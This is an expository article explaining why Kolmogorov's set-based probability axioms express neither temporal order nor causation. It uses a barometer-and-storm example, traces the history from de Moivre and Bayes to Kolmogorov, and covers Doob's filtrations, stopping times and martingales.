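# Why classical probability theory cannot by itself express causality or the temporal order of events

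## What a probability space contains, and what is claimed to be missing

Probability theory is the mathematics of chance and uncertainty. Its standard form dates from 1933, when the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published a monograph of 62 pages, the *Grundbegriffe der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, which rests the whole subject on six axioms about sets. Shafer and Vovk (2003), in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, describe the book as a synthesis of ideas that were mostly in circulation already. Writers who contrast this theory with the probability rules of quantum physics call it classical probability. (Historians also use the word for an older theory, which starts from equally likely cases.)

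In Kolmogorov's theory an event is a set of possible outcomes. Sets have members and may overlap, but no set precedes or produces another. Reasoning about temporal order or about cause and effect therefore requires something that the axioms do not supply. Statisticians, computer scientists and psychologists disagree about how much follows from this.

### Outcomes, events and "and"

A probability model starts with an experiment, which here means anything that can turn out in more than one way. The modeler lists the possible outcomes in advance, so that exactly one of them will be the actual outcome. An event is a set of outcomes, and it occurs when the actual outcome belongs to the set. Blitzstein and Hwang (2015), in *Introduction to Probability*, picture each outcome as a pebble and an event as a group of pebbles, with the experiment selecting one pebble.

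A weather station has a mercury barometer. Let L be the event that the mercury drops below a certain level on a given day, and S the event that a storm hits that day. There are four outcomes: both happen, only L, only S, or neither. The probabilities here are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Storm (S) | No storm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mercury falls (L) | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
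| Mercury does not fall | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) takes this example from a 1969 work by Jeffrey, in which a drop in air pressure lowers the mercury and, shortly afterwards, brings a storm. The mercury falls (L) before the storm (S) and does not cause it, but the table contains neither fact.

As sets, L contains the outcomes "both" and "only L", and S contains "both" and "only S". The event "L and S" is their intersection, the set of outcomes they share. Here it contains only the outcome "both", which has probability 0.24. "S and L" is the same set, so the order of the letters makes no difference.

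In English, "he took the medicine and fell ill" and "he fell ill and took the medicine" tell different stories, because a listener hears "and" as "and then". Intersection, which represents "and" in probability theory, does not carry this meaning. The theory also uses "event" differently. A storm in the ordinary sense happens at a particular time and place, but the event S is a set of two outcomes, and a set has no date. Some philosophers assign probabilities to sentences instead of sets, but this does not restore temporal order, since "L and S" and "S and L" are logically equivalent.

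Park, Schölkopf and colleagues (2023), in *A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality*, give the modern definition of a probability space compactly. It has three parts:

- a set of outcomes;
- a collection of events, which includes the whole set, the complement of every event in the collection (the outcomes outside it), and the union of any sequence of events in the collection (the outcomes in at least one of them);
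- a rule that gives each event a number between 0 and 1, gives the whole set the number 1, and adds up the numbers of events that have no outcome in common.

A probability space contains nothing else. The weather example has four outcomes and therefore sixteen possible events, from the empty set to the set of all four. "The mercury fell before the storm broke" is not one of these events, because the table has a single outcome, "both", for days on which the mercury fell first and days on which the storm came first.

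### Conditional probability, independence and random variables

The conditional probability of S given L, written P(S|L), is the probability of L and S together divided by the probability of L, provided that L has a probability above zero. In the picture with the pebbles, one throws away every pebble outside L and scales up the mass of the rest until it totals 1. For the barometer:

P(S|L) = 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80

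P(L|S) = 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80

A storm hits on 80% of the days when the mercury falls, and the mercury falls on 80% of the days when a storm hits. The two figures agree because L and S both have probability 0.30. In general P(S|L) and P(L|S) differ, and confusing them is a well-known error in courtrooms and clinics.

Multiplying out the definition gives the product rule, P(L and S) = P(L) × P(S|L) = P(S) × P(L|S). A tree diagram of the rule can branch first on the mercury or first on the storm, and both trees end in the same four outcomes with the same four probabilities. People often draw the mercury first, which makes the tree look like a timeline. Blitzstein and Hwang remark that the product rule for n events is really n! theorems in one, since the events can go in any order, so three events give six expansions of the same probability. Some expansions are easier to compute than others, often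 the one that follows the order in which the events happen, but the rule holds for all of them.

Two events are independent when the probability of both equals the product of their separate probabilities. L and S are far from independent, because the product is 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, while the probability of both in the table is 0.24. Like the intersection, independence has no direction, so if L is independent of S, then S is independent of L.

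A random variable assigns a number to each outcome. Let X be 1 on days when the mercury falls and 0 on other days, and let Y be 1 on days with a storm and 0 on other days. The table then gives the joint distribution of X and Y, which is the probability of each combination of their values. Most of the later literature uses variables and joint distributions instead of events and sets, but a statement such as "X = 1" still defines a set of outcomes, here the set L.

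### What "given" means

Readers can easily misread the vertical bar in P(S|L), which means "given L", as "after L has happened" or "because of L".

A textbook chapter, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Conditional Probability* (2015), addresses the first misreading with the example of a hockey team playing a best-of-three series. The team wins its first game with probability 1/2. It wins each later game with probability 2/3 after a win and 1/3 after a loss. The probability that it wins the series, given that it won the first game, is 7/9. The chapter then calculates the reverse, the probability that the team won the first game given that it won the series, and the answer is again 7/9. Some people find the reversed question absurd because the first game is over by the time the series is decided, but the calculation still works because the mathematical theory, in the chapter's words, "contains no notion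 of one event preceding another". A fan who has heard only the final result could sensibly ask the reversed question.

When the two conditional probabilities are unequal, their relative size still doesn't show which event came first. In an example from Blitzstein and Hwang, someone draws two cards from a shuffled deck without putting the first one back. The probability that the second card is red, given that the first is a heart, is 25/51. The probability that the first is a heart, given that the second is red, is half as much, 25/102. Here the probability of the later event given the earlier one is larger. If the events are instead that the *first* card is red and the *second* is a heart, that probability becomes 25/102, and the probability of the earlier event given the later one is 25/51. The probabilities differ only because red cards are twice as common as hearts.

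A probability space cannot express "because of" either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whenever one event raises the probability of another, the second also raises the probability of the first, so raising the probability of an event is not enough to make something its cause. In the table, the probability of a storm is 0.80 on days when the mercury falls and 0.06 / 0.70, or about 0.09, on days when it does not. If this made L a cause of S, storms would also be a cause of falling mercury. In fact neither causes the other, since air pressure causes both. *Understanding, Explanation, and Active Inference*, a paper about how an agent might infer the causes of its own behaviour, gives the same warning about Bayes' theorem, the formula that turns P(S|L) into P(L|S). The theorem is symmetrical, so it does not justify reading a conditional probability as a causal statement.

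In P(S|L), "given" restricts attention to the days on which the mercury falls, and the probability is the share of those days that have a storm. Blitzstein and Hwang describe conditional probability in terms of how much information observing one event provides about another, regardless of which came first or whether either caused the other.

### Three claims that need separating

Authors who complain that probability theory leaves out time or causation may have any of these in mind:

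- **Order.** The rules of probability do not determine which of two events came first.
- **Cause.** The rules of probability do not determine which of two events, if either, produced the other.
- **Impossibility.** No probability model, however large, could represent order or causation.

This section is about the claims concerning order and cause. They do not imply the much stronger claim of impossibility, which is disputed.

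Temporal order and causation are also separate from each other. Someone can know the order of two events without knowing the cause, as with the barometer, whose mercury falls before the storm but does not cause it. There can also be a causal direction without an obvious temporal order. Park and colleagues consider the altitude and temperature of a randomly chosen place. Changing the altitude would change the temperature, while heating the place would not change its altitude, yet neither quantity obviously happens before the other. Their joint distribution is the same whichever way the influence runs, so the causal direction has to be specified separately.

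The best-known statement of the claim about cause is by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *Causal inference in statistics*, Pearl (2009) points out that one cannot tell from the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases whether curing the symptoms would cure the disease. He uses this to distinguish associational concepts from causal ones. A concept is associational if it can be defined from a joint distribution of observed variables alone, as correlation and conditional independence can, and causal if it cannot, as with influence, effect and intervention. The same distinction applies to the barometer. The table gives a storm probability of 0.80 for days on which the mercury falls, but it has no entry for days on which a technician pushes the mercury down by hand.

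### What "by itself" rules out

The rules of probability are distinct from the models built with them, and a model can include as much information about time as its builder chooses.

Kolmogorov's own example, which Shafer and Vovk translate, is a coin flipped twice, with four possible outcomes: heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–heads and tails–tails. These outcomes show the order of the flips only because the reader takes the left-hand word to stand for the earlier flip. The axioms would apply to the four outcomes in the same way if the two words stood for two coins that land at the same moment.

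The same method works for the weather. Splitting the outcome "both" into "both, mercury first", with probability 0.23, and "both, storm first", with probability 0.01, gives five outcomes and makes "the mercury fell before the storm broke" an event like any other. The larger model represents order because someone observed the weather and recorded the order. In the calculation, "mercury first" is only a name, and renaming that outcome "type A" would leave every probability the same.

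In Blitzstein and Hwang's puzzle about a family with two children, the word "elder" likewise serves only to single out one child. If the elder child is a girl, the probability that both are girls is 1/2. If we know only that at least one is a girl, it is 1/3. Birth order itself doesn't matter, because the probability is also 1/2 if we know that the younger child is a girl, or that a child singled out in advance in any other way is a girl.

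Causation is harder than temporal order to add by splitting outcomes. An observer at the station can record whether the mercury fell before the storm, but has no comparable observation to record for "the mercury caused the storm". The missing information concerns a different set of days, when somebody interferes with the barometer, and those days need their own table of probabilities.

Greenland (2020) argues in *The causal foundations of applied probability and statistics* that statistical science, as opposed to mathematical statistics, needs realistic causal models of whatever generates the data, even when the aim is only to describe. On this view, working statisticians constantly use causal knowledge that they do not get from the probability calculus.

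Claims of impossibility tend to come from loose wording. Park and colleagues write that the study of causality began from the observation that probability theory and statistics "cannot encode the notion of causality". This could mean that the axioms contain no causal notion, which is true. It could also mean that nothing constructed from probabilities can have causal content. That is a stronger claim, and Park and colleagues themselves add a family of further probability distributions to a probability space. Pearl's wording is closer to the stronger claim. He holds that any mathematical treatment of causes needs new notation, because the existing syntax cannot express even the simple fact that symptoms do not cause diseases.

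*Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner, 2025) rejects this view. Pearl's distinction between statistical and causal concepts refers to the distribution of the *observed* variables, but a modeller can write a single joint distribution that covers both the situation people observed and the one in which somebody intervenes. The modeller can then answer causal questions with ordinary probability, and causal notation becomes a convenient shorthand. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to a habit of using "statistical" only for methods that deal with associations among observed variables.

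There is a parallel argument about order. *On Universality of Classical Probability with Contextually Labeled Random Variables* (2017) responds to the objection that joint occurrence is commutative in classical probability, whereas the order of two events generally affects their joint probability in quantum mechanics and in experiments on behaviour. The paper argues that this objection rests on careless labelling. If a question answered first and the same question answered second are treated as two random variables, as the paper says they should be, the conflict with classical probability disappears.

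These replies count against impossibility, but they do not refute the claims about order and cause, because in both replies the modeller supplies the extra content. Mlodozeniec and colleagues acknowledge this. In their main example, on aspirin and headaches, they must assume that a given dose acts on a given headache in the same way whether the patient chose the dose or somebody else assigned it. That assumption is reasonable for aspirin, but no axiom of probability implies it.

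## From successive events to sets, 1718 to 1933

Kolmogorov's axioms contain no temporal order, but earlier probability theory had one. Its eighteenth-century founders mostly studied games in which players throw dice or draw cards one after another, and their main rule for combining probabilities referred to a first event and a second. The order dropped out gradually over the next two centuries, and Kolmogorov completed the change by starting from sets.

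### De Moivre's bet in two steps

Abraham de Moivre, a French mathematician who lived in London, first published *The Doctrine of Chances* in 1718. In it he describes a player who has a heap of 13 cards of one colour and tries to draw first the ace and then the two. Taken separately, each card has a 1/13 probability of being drawn. But once the ace is out, only 12 cards remain, so the probability of drawing the two becomes 1/12, and the probability of drawing the ace and then the two is 1/13 × 1/12 = 1/156. If the player instead draws one card from each of two heaps, hoping for two aces, the first draw doesn't affect the second, and the probability is 1/13 × 1/13 = 1/169. De Moivre calls the connection between the two draws from a single heap a "dependency of Order".

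De Moivre teaches the rule through examples like these in the 1718 introduction, and in the 1756 edition of *The Doctrine of Chances* he also proves it with a bet. A player will receive £90 if two events both happen, the first with probability 3/5 and the second with probability 4/9. Once the first event has happened, the player's claim is worth 4/9 × £90 = £40 until the second is settled. At the start, the player has a 3/5 chance of obtaining that £40 claim, so the bet is worth 3/5 × £40 = £24. Dividing £24 by the £90 prize gives 4/15, the product of the two probabilities. The events in this proof are independent, but the reasoning also covers dependent events, as long as 4/9 is the probability of the second event once the first has happened.

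Mathematicians called the result the rule of compound probability. It is the product rule of modern textbooks, but de Moivre understood it differently. Shafer (2021), in *On the History and Limitations of Probability Updating*, points out that de Moivre built joint probabilities for the events of interest from simpler ingredients, rather than starting with them. These ingredients included the probability of the second event "when the first shall have been consider'd as having happen'd". Shafer reads this as an ordinary probability in a new situation in the game, the one the player faces after the first event. According to Shafer and Vovk, other authors of the period also evaluated every probability in a particular situation, and used phrases such as "after A has happened" only to identify that situation.

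However, the order in de Moivre's rule was not always an order in time. For several dependent events, the 1756 edition recommends that the reader "distinguish by thought the order of those events", treating one as the first, another as the second, and so on. The reader may choose whichever order makes the calculation easiest. De Moivre's definition of dependence is also symmetric, since two events are dependent when the happening of either alters the probability of the other. His definition of independence sounds more causal, since it requires that the happening of one event "neither forwards nor obstructs" the happening of the other.

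### Bayes's two propositions

Richard Price found *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances* among the papers left by his friend Thomas Bayes, an English minister, and sent it to the Royal Society in 1763. The essay defines the probability of an event as the value of a claim that depends on the event, divided by the amount the claim pays if the event happens. If a ticket that pays £100 in the event of a storm is worth £30, the probability of a storm is 0.30.

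Bayes's third proposition is the rule of compound probability for "two subsequent events", one of which follows the other. The barometer from the previous section can stand in for his algebra. The mercury falls on 30% of days, a storm hits on 30% of days, and the storm comes after the fall in the mercury. Take a ticket that pays £100 if both happen today, and call its unknown value in the morning £V. If the mercury falls, a storm has probability 0.80 and the ticket becomes worth £80, so the holder gains £(80 − V). If the mercury does not fall, the holder loses £V. Bayes has already shown that the probability of an event is to the probability of its failure as the loss is to the gain:

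0.30 : 0.70 = V : (80 − V)

This gives V = 24, so the probability of both events is 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24. (The match with de Moivre's £24 is a coincidence.) Like de Moivre, Bayes compares a ticket's value at one stage of a game with its value at a later stage.

Bayes's fifth proposition reasons from the later event to the earlier one. Someone discovers that the second event has happened and guesses from this that the first happened too. The probability that the guess is right is the probability of both events divided by the probability of the second. For the barometer, this is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80.

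Bayes built a separate argument for this result, which a modern reader would get by dividing. His argument begins with a game that can last many days. A ticket pays £100 if the mercury also falls on the first day that has a storm. Call the ticket's value £X. The chance that both happen today is 0.24, which is worth £24. There is also a 0.70 chance that no storm comes today, in which case the holder still has the same ticket tomorrow. So X = 24 + 0.70X, which gives X = 80.

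Suppose the holder hears that a storm has hit today but does not yet know whether the mercury fell. Bayes argues that the ticket must still be worth £80. If the news lowered its value, the holder ought to pay something to return to the position before the news, and to pay again every time similar news arrived. If the news raised its value, the holder ought to repeatedly turn down money offered for going back. Bayes considers both results absurd, so the value stays at £80, and the probability that the mercury fell, now that the storm is known, is 0.80.

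In *Bayes's Two Arguments for The Rule of Conditioning*, Shafer (1982) concludes that Bayes's argument for his third proposition becomes rigorous if one draws a rooted tree, a diagram that starts from a single point and branches each time something is settled. He finds the argument for the fifth proposition unsound, and in 2021 he still called it erroneous, though he noted that this was his opinion.

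A tree for the barometer shows the difference between the arguments. It branches first on the mercury and then on the storm. When the mercury falls, the game reaches a point where a ticket has a definite price, and the third proposition needs only that price and the price at the start. The tree has no point where a storm has hit but the mercury is still undecided, because storms appear only at two end points, one after the mercury has fallen and one after it has failed to fall. The ticket's value to somebody who has heard only about the storm depends on how the news reached them, which the tree does not show. For example, if a colleague telephones about storms only when the barometer failed to give warning, the call makes the ticket worthless.

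### How the order faded

Price, who edited the essay, gave the fifth proposition a different meaning in a footnote. He asked for the probability that a certain event, when it happens, will be accompanied by another "to be determined at the same time". In this version neither event comes first, and the difficulty Bayes's long argument was meant to overcome disappears.

A century later, the historian Isaac Todhunter saw little purpose in that argument. In *A History of the Mathematical Theory of Probability* (1865), he called Bayes's account of the general laws "excessively obscure" and complained that Bayes arrived at the fifth proposition "by a strange process". He thought Price had understood the proposition better than Bayes had. To apply it, Todhunter multiplied the probability he wanted by the probability of the second event, set the product equal to the probability of both, and divided.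 This uses the compound rule with the later event placed first. Bayes evidently thought this reversal needed its own proof, but Todhunter did not remark on it.

The classical definition of probability had encouraged this indifference from the start. Under it, the probability of an event is the number of equally likely cases that favour the event divided by the number of all cases. Shafer and Vovk (2006), in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, set out a proof of the compound rule based on this definition. The proof was still standard in textbooks at the beginning of the twentieth century. In De Moivre's card example, there are 156 ordered pairs of different cards from a heap of 13. The ace is first in 12 of them, and the two is second in one of those 12, so the probability of both is 1/156 = 12/156 × 1/12. The proof involves no bets and no stages. Starting with the 12 pairs that have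 the two second, then counting those that also have the ace first, gives the same product.

Some authors still kept track of order when it affected the count. Waring, in *On the principles of translating algebraic quantities into probable relations and annuities* (Cambridge, 1792), distinguishes events that happen in a given order from events that may happen in any order. In two trials, the chance of getting both A and B is twice as high if either may come first as it is if A must come first. When a die is thrown twice, the probability of a six followed by a five is 1/36, while the probability of a six and a five in either order is 2/36.

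In 1887, Shafer reports, the economist Francis Edgeworth used "conditional probability" for the probability of an effect given a cause, so the term still implied a causal order. In 1901 the mathematician Felix Hausdorff introduced a symbol, p with a subscript F, for the probability of one event relative to another event F. According to Shafer and Vovk, Hausdorff explained that the symbol applied to any two events, regardless of their temporal or logical relationship. An influential textbook by Emanuel Czuber adopted the symbol in 1903, and Kolmogorov used it in 1933, together with the word "conditional". The modern vertical bar comes from a 1931 book by Harold Jeffreys.

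### Kolmogorov's axioms

Geometry was the other half of the background. Nineteenth-century authors could not count cases when a quantity varied continuously, so they compared lengths, areas or volumes instead. Around 1900 the French mathematicians Émile Borel and Henri Lebesgue extended length and area to a much wider class of sets, in what became measure theory. Borel applied it to coin tossing in 1909. David Hilbert had challenged mathematicians in 1900 to find axioms for probability. Shafer and Vovk trace a series of attempts, from two doctoral dissertations in the following decade to an early one by Kolmogorov in 1927.

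Kolmogorov's 1933 axioms concern a set of outcomes and a collection of its subsets, the events. In modern wording they are:

1. The union, the intersection and the difference of any two events are also events. (The difference of A and B contains the outcomes of A that do not belong to B.)
2. The set of all outcomes is an event.
3. Every event A has a probability P(A), which is a real number and not negative.
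4. The set of all outcomes has probability 1.
5. If A and B have no outcome in common, the probability of their union is P(A) + P(B).
6. If A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on are events, each lying inside its predecessor, and no outcome belongs to all of them, then P(Aₙ) approaches 0 as n grows.

The sixth axiom matters only when there are infinitely many events. Given the other five, it is equivalent to requiring that probabilities add up over an infinite sequence of events with no outcomes in common, and modern lists such as ProofWiki's *Kolmogorov Axioms* state that requirement directly. "Predecessor" in the sixth axiom refers to the numbering of the sets, not to which of them happens first.

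Mathematicians call the rule P a probability measure, by analogy with area. Kolmogorov's six axioms don't include conditional probability. He defines it afterwards as the quotient given in the previous section, so the compound rule needs no proof. Shafer dates the general shift to the middle of the twentieth century, when probabilists decided it was more convenient to start from a measure, and a formula that had followed from the compound rule became a definition.

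The change reverses the direction of de Moivre's calculation. De Moivre knew that the ace had probability 1/13 and that the two would then have probability 1/12, and he multiplied these to get 1/156. Someone following Kolmogorov starts by giving each of the 156 ordered pairs the probability 1/156. The event "ace in first place" contains 12 pairs, so it has probability 1/13, and dividing 1/156 by 1/13 gives 1/12. This calculation does not refer to a moment at which the ace has left the heap. The same definition also gives 1/12 for the probability that the ace is in first place, given that the two is in second place, although at no point in the game has a player drawn the second card but not the first.

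The definition of conditional probability as a quotient of two probabilities gives the number in Bayes's fifth proposition without requiring his argument. It does not answer Shafer's objection, which concerns what a ticket is worth after a piece of news, because the quotient does not settle that value.

Kolmogorov did not think the axioms were a complete account of probability. In a 1939 letter that Shafer and Vovk reproduce, he agreed that the formal axioms should come with an analysis of their real meaning. By 1963 he was complaining that the axioms' success had led many mathematicians to lose interest in how probability theory applies to the real world.

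### One set and two trees

Once probability is defined on sets, the joint probability of two events cannot indicate which came first. The intersection of A and B, written A ∩ B, is the same set as B ∩ A, and the axioms assign each set only one probability, so P(A ∩ B) equals P(B ∩ A) under every probability measure.

Waring's two answers are consistent with this. "Six on the first throw and five on the second" and "five on the first throw and six on the second" are different sets of outcomes because the throws are labelled "first" and "second". Each event can still be written with its two parts in either order.

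The product rule has the same symmetry, since it can start from either event, and each starting point corresponds to a tree. The trees are easier to compare when the events have unequal probabilities, so suppose the station buys a more sensitive barometer, whose mercury falls on 40% of days. Storms still hit on 30% of days, and both events happen on 24%. L is again the event that the mercury falls, and S the event that a storm hits.

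| Outcome | Tree that starts with the mercury | Tree that starts with the storm | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 0.40 × 0.60 | 0.30 × 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Only L | 0.40 × 0.40 | 0.70 × 16/70 | 0.16 |
| Only S | 0.60 × 0.10 | 0.30 × 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Neither | 0.60 × 0.90 | 0.70 × 54/70 | 0.54 |

Somebody who believed that storms come first and the mercury responds could draw the second tree and would get the same measure as somebody who drew the first. Anyone who has only the last column can reconstruct both trees but cannot choose between them. A tree shows which branching comes first, and the step from tree to measure discards that order. De Moivre and Bayes reasoned with something like trees, whereas Kolmogorov's theory starts with the measure.

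### Exchanging two outcomes

In the original barometer example, with 30% for both events, exchanging the outcomes shows that no formula computed from the table can pick out the earlier event, whether it uses intersections, products or anything else.

The four outcomes in that table are "both" (0.24), "only L" (0.06), "only S" (0.06) and "neither" (0.64). L consists of "both" and "only L", and S consists of "both" and "only S", so exchanging "only L" with "only S" and leaving the other two outcomes alone turns L into S and S into L. Every event keeps its probability, because the two exchanged outcomes are equally probable. The exchange also preserves set operations. Exchanging the outcomes in two events and then taking their intersection gives the same result as taking the intersection first and exchanging afterwards, and the same is true of unions and complements.

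Take any relation between two events whose definition uses only probabilities and set operations. The definition can be as long as one likes, and it may refer to "some third event" or to "every event". The exchange leaves all of its ingredients as they were. If R stands for the relation, then

R holds from L to S exactly when R holds from S to L.

L and S each raise the other's probability from 0.30 to 0.80. The event "only L" lies inside L and outside S and has a probability below 0.10, and the same is true of "only S" with L and S swapped. A more elaborate definition would take longer to check but would give the same symmetric result.

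"Before" holds in only one direction. If the mercury falls before the storm, the storm does not come before the mercury falls. A relation built from probabilities and set operations has to hold between L and S in both directions or in neither, so "before" cannot be such a relation.

The barometer is a poor test for causation, because neither event causes the other, and a relation that held in neither direction would give the right answer by luck. The station's cellar does better. Suppose that it floods on 30% of days and that 24% of days have both a storm and a flood, which gives the same four probabilities as before. Here storms cause floods and floods do not cause storms. The exchange works just as it did for the mercury, so a relation defined from probabilities and set operations cannot hold from storm to flood without also holding from flood to storm. Causation holds only from storm to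 flood. (In a feedback loop each of two quantities affects the other, but at different times, so the influence between any two dated events still runs one way.)

### When the probabilities are unequal

The exchange requires "only L" and "only S" to have the same probability, so L and S must be equally probable. With the sensitive barometer they are not, and one-way relations do exist, such as "is more probable than". The two conditional probabilities also differ, since P(S|L) is 0.60 and P(L|S) is 0.80, and someone might hope to infer a direction from the difference.

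As with the hearts and red cards in the previous section, P(B|A) and P(A|B) differ only because one event is more common than the other. Both fractions have the numerator P(A ∩ B), but the denominator is P(A) in the first and P(B) in the second. If A and B sometimes happen together, P(B|A) is therefore larger than P(A|B) exactly when B is more common than A, and the more common event may come first or second.

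A more complicated formula has the same problem. Suppose the cellar floods on 40% of days, and 24% of days have both a flood and a storm. The four probabilities now match those of the sensitive barometer, with the flood in place of the falling mercury. But the mercury falls before the storm, while the cellar floods after it. A formula that uses only the four probabilities must give the same order in both cases, so its answer is wrong for either the mercury or the cellar.

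This comparison works for tables of any size, whenever two situations share the same probabilities but differ in the order or causes of their events. Someone could block it by assuming that one of the two situations never arises. We might then be able to infer a direction from the probabilities, and some theories of causation rely on such assumptions. But an assumption like this restricts what the world can be like, and it would have to be added to the six axioms.

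### Adding labels

The argument applies to relations defined from the probabilities and the sets alone. A modeller can still build a larger space, as the previous section did by splitting the outcome "both" into "both, mercury first" and "both, storm first".

In the larger table, swapping "only L" with "only S" still turns L into S and S into L, and it leaves every probability and the event "both, mercury first" unchanged. The probabilities are therefore equally compatible with L having come first on the days in that event and with S having come first. The modeller chooses between these readings by stating what the label means.

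A modeller can also treat the hour at which the mercury fell and the hour at which the storm broke as two random variables. The event that the first is smaller than the second then has a probability, but the order in this model comes from the clock used to record the hours.

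## Time added as an index and as growing information, 1930s to 1950s

In the 1930s probabilists wanted a rigorous theory of things that change by chance over time, such as a gambler's fortune or the position of a drifting particle. Kolmogorov's axioms do not mention time, so probabilists labelled the random variables with times, which left the axioms unchanged. Recording the hour of each event is a simple case of this method. By 1953 the American mathematician Joseph Doob had added, also without changing the axioms, a growing collection of events that represents what an observer can know at each moment.

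### Random variables with dates

A stochastic process is a family of random variables, each labelled with a time. If someone keeps tossing a coin, X₁ is the result of the first toss, X₂ the result of the second, and so on. An outcome in this model is a whole history, an endless sequence that might begin heads, tails, tails, heads. "Heads on the third toss" is the set of all histories with heads in third place, so it is an event in the usual sense.

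The flooding cellar at the weather station is a useful example here. Suppose that water now takes a day to seep in. Storms hit on 30% of days, and one day's weather is independent of the next. The cellar floods with probability 0.80 on the day after a storm and with probability 6/70 on other days, which makes 30% of days overall. Then:

P(storm on Monday and flood on Tuesday) = 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24

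P(flood on Monday and storm on Tuesday) = 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09

The second calculation is a plain product because Monday's flood depends on Sunday's weather, which has no bearing on Tuesday's.

As with Waring's dice, one can write the two parts of either event in any order without harm, because each part carries its own date. Exchanging the dates produces a different set of histories, and here that set has a lower probability. (Some later models of survey answers use dates in the same way.)

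### Kolmogorov's consistency theorem

A theorem in Kolmogorov's 1933 monograph lets a modeller build a process from finite tables of probabilities. The modeller cannot build it by giving each infinite history a probability, because with a fair coin every infinite history has probability 0.

The modeller supplies a joint distribution for every finite selection of times, and these distributions must agree wherever they overlap. For a fair coin, the distribution for the first two tosses gives each of the four possible pairs probability 1/4, and the distribution for the first three gives each of the eight triples probability 1/8. Adding the probabilities of "heads, tails, heads" and "heads, tails, tails" gives 1/4, the same probability that the two-toss distribution gives "heads, tails". If all the distributions agree in this way, the theorem guarantees a probability measure on whole histories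 that reproduces every one of them. Bingham (2005), in *Doob*, describes the resulting process as one infinite-dimensional object that unifies infinitely many finite-dimensional ones.

Shafer and Vovk point out that Percy Daniell had proved a closely related theorem in 1919, without thinking about probability. In Kolmogorov's version, the labels can come from any set. They may be moments or places on a map, and even when they are moments, the theorem does not use their order.

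The theorem also has a gap when time is continuous. According to Shafer and Vovk, when Kolmogorov's construction is applied to Brownian motion, the jittery movement of a particle suspended in a fluid, it does not count "the path has no jumps" as an event and so gives it no probability. Meyer (2009) explains in *Stochastic Processes from 1950 to the Present* that this is because the statement concerns every instant, while measure theory can handle only as many instants as one could number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Doob's 1953 book, *Stochastic Processes*, showed how to construct suitable probability spaces for such processes.

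### One draw, revealed gradually

In Meyer's account, Kolmogorov's set of outcomes is like a giant urn from which somebody draws a single ball. The French probabilist Paul Lévy made the more basic objection that chance enters a random evolution at every moment, not just once. Doob kept the single draw but supposed that the observer learns its result gradually.

The mathematical form of this idea is a filtration. It assigns a collection of events to each time, and each collection includes all the earlier ones. The collection for a given time contains the events that an observer can settle by then, which means knowing whether the actual history belongs to them. For two tosses of a coin, with HT standing for heads and then tails, the filtration is:

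| Time | Events the observer can settle |
| --- | --- |
| Before the first toss | The empty set; the whole set {HH, HT, TH, TT} |
| After the first toss | Those two; "first toss heads" {HH, HT}; "first toss tails" {TH, TT} |
| After the second toss | All sixteen: the empty set, four single outcomes, six pairs, four triples and the whole set |

The event "at least one head", {HH, HT, TH}, appears only in the last row. Heads on the first toss would show that it occurred, but tails would leave it undecided. An event enters the collection after the first toss only if the observer will then know whether it occurred, however that toss lands.

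A process is adapted to a filtration if the observer knows the value of each variable by that variable's date. The number of heads so far is adapted, but the final number of heads is not if the modeller dates it to the first toss.

A stopping time is a random moment that the observer can recognise when it arrives. Formally, for every time t, the event "the moment has come by t" belongs to the collection for t. Meyer's example is an insurance company waiting for the first fire of 1998. At the end of January the company knows whether that fire has happened. The time of the last fire of 1997 is not a stopping time, because nobody can tell that a fire in November was the last one until December has passed without another.

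A martingale is an adapted process whose expected next value, given everything the observer knows so far, equals its present value. *J. L. Doob (27 February 1910–7 June 2004)* (Yor, 2009) gives a player's gain in a fair game as the typical case. Suppose a player starts with £10, wins £1 for each head and loses £1 for each tail. The table below shows the player's money under four plans.

| History | Leave after toss 1 | Leave after toss 2 | Leave at the first head, or after toss 2 | Leave at the better of the two moments |
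| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH | £11 | £12 | £11 | £12 |
| HT | £11 | £10 | £11 | £11 |
| TH | £9 | £10 | £10 | £10 |
| TT | £9 | £8 | £8 | £9 |
| Average | £10 | £10 | £10 | £10.50 |

Leaving at the first head is a stopping time, and the average stays at £10. Doob's stopping theorem extends this to every martingale and every stopping time with a fixed upper limit. The last plan does better because it requires foresight. After a head on the first toss, the player would have to know whether the second will also be a head. All four plans use the same outcomes with the same probabilities, so distinguishing a fair plan from one that requires foresight takes the filtration as well as the probability space.

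### From Ville's bets to Doob's book

Martingales came from a rival approach to probability. In 1919 the applied mathematician Richard von Mises proposed basing probability on infinite random sequences, which he called collectives. In a collective of coin tosses, the proportion of heads approaches a limit, and no permissible rule for selecting tosses changes that limit. A permissible rule may use the results that precede a toss but not the result of the toss itself, because otherwise one could select only the heads (Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, 2009, *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*).

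Jean Ville, a French mathematician, replaced the selection of tosses with betting strategies in a thesis of 1939. Shafer (2008), in *Using game-theoretic probability for probability judgment*, sets out the game. In each round a gambler announces a stake and then sees the result. With a fair coin, a stake of £s wins £s/2 on heads and loses £s/2 on tails, and a negative stake is a bet on tails. Ville proved that a gambler can bet without ever going into debt so that the capital grows without limit unless the proportion of heads approaches one half. One strategy that Ville suggested turns £1 into

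2ⁿ × r!(n − r)! / (n + 1)!

pounds after r heads in n tosses. Ten heads in a row turn £1 into about £93, while five heads in ten tosses leave about 37 pence. In a more general version of the game, the price of each bet is the probability of heads given all the results so far. In both versions the stake has to come before the result, just as the adapted processes of the later theory use only what the observer already knows.

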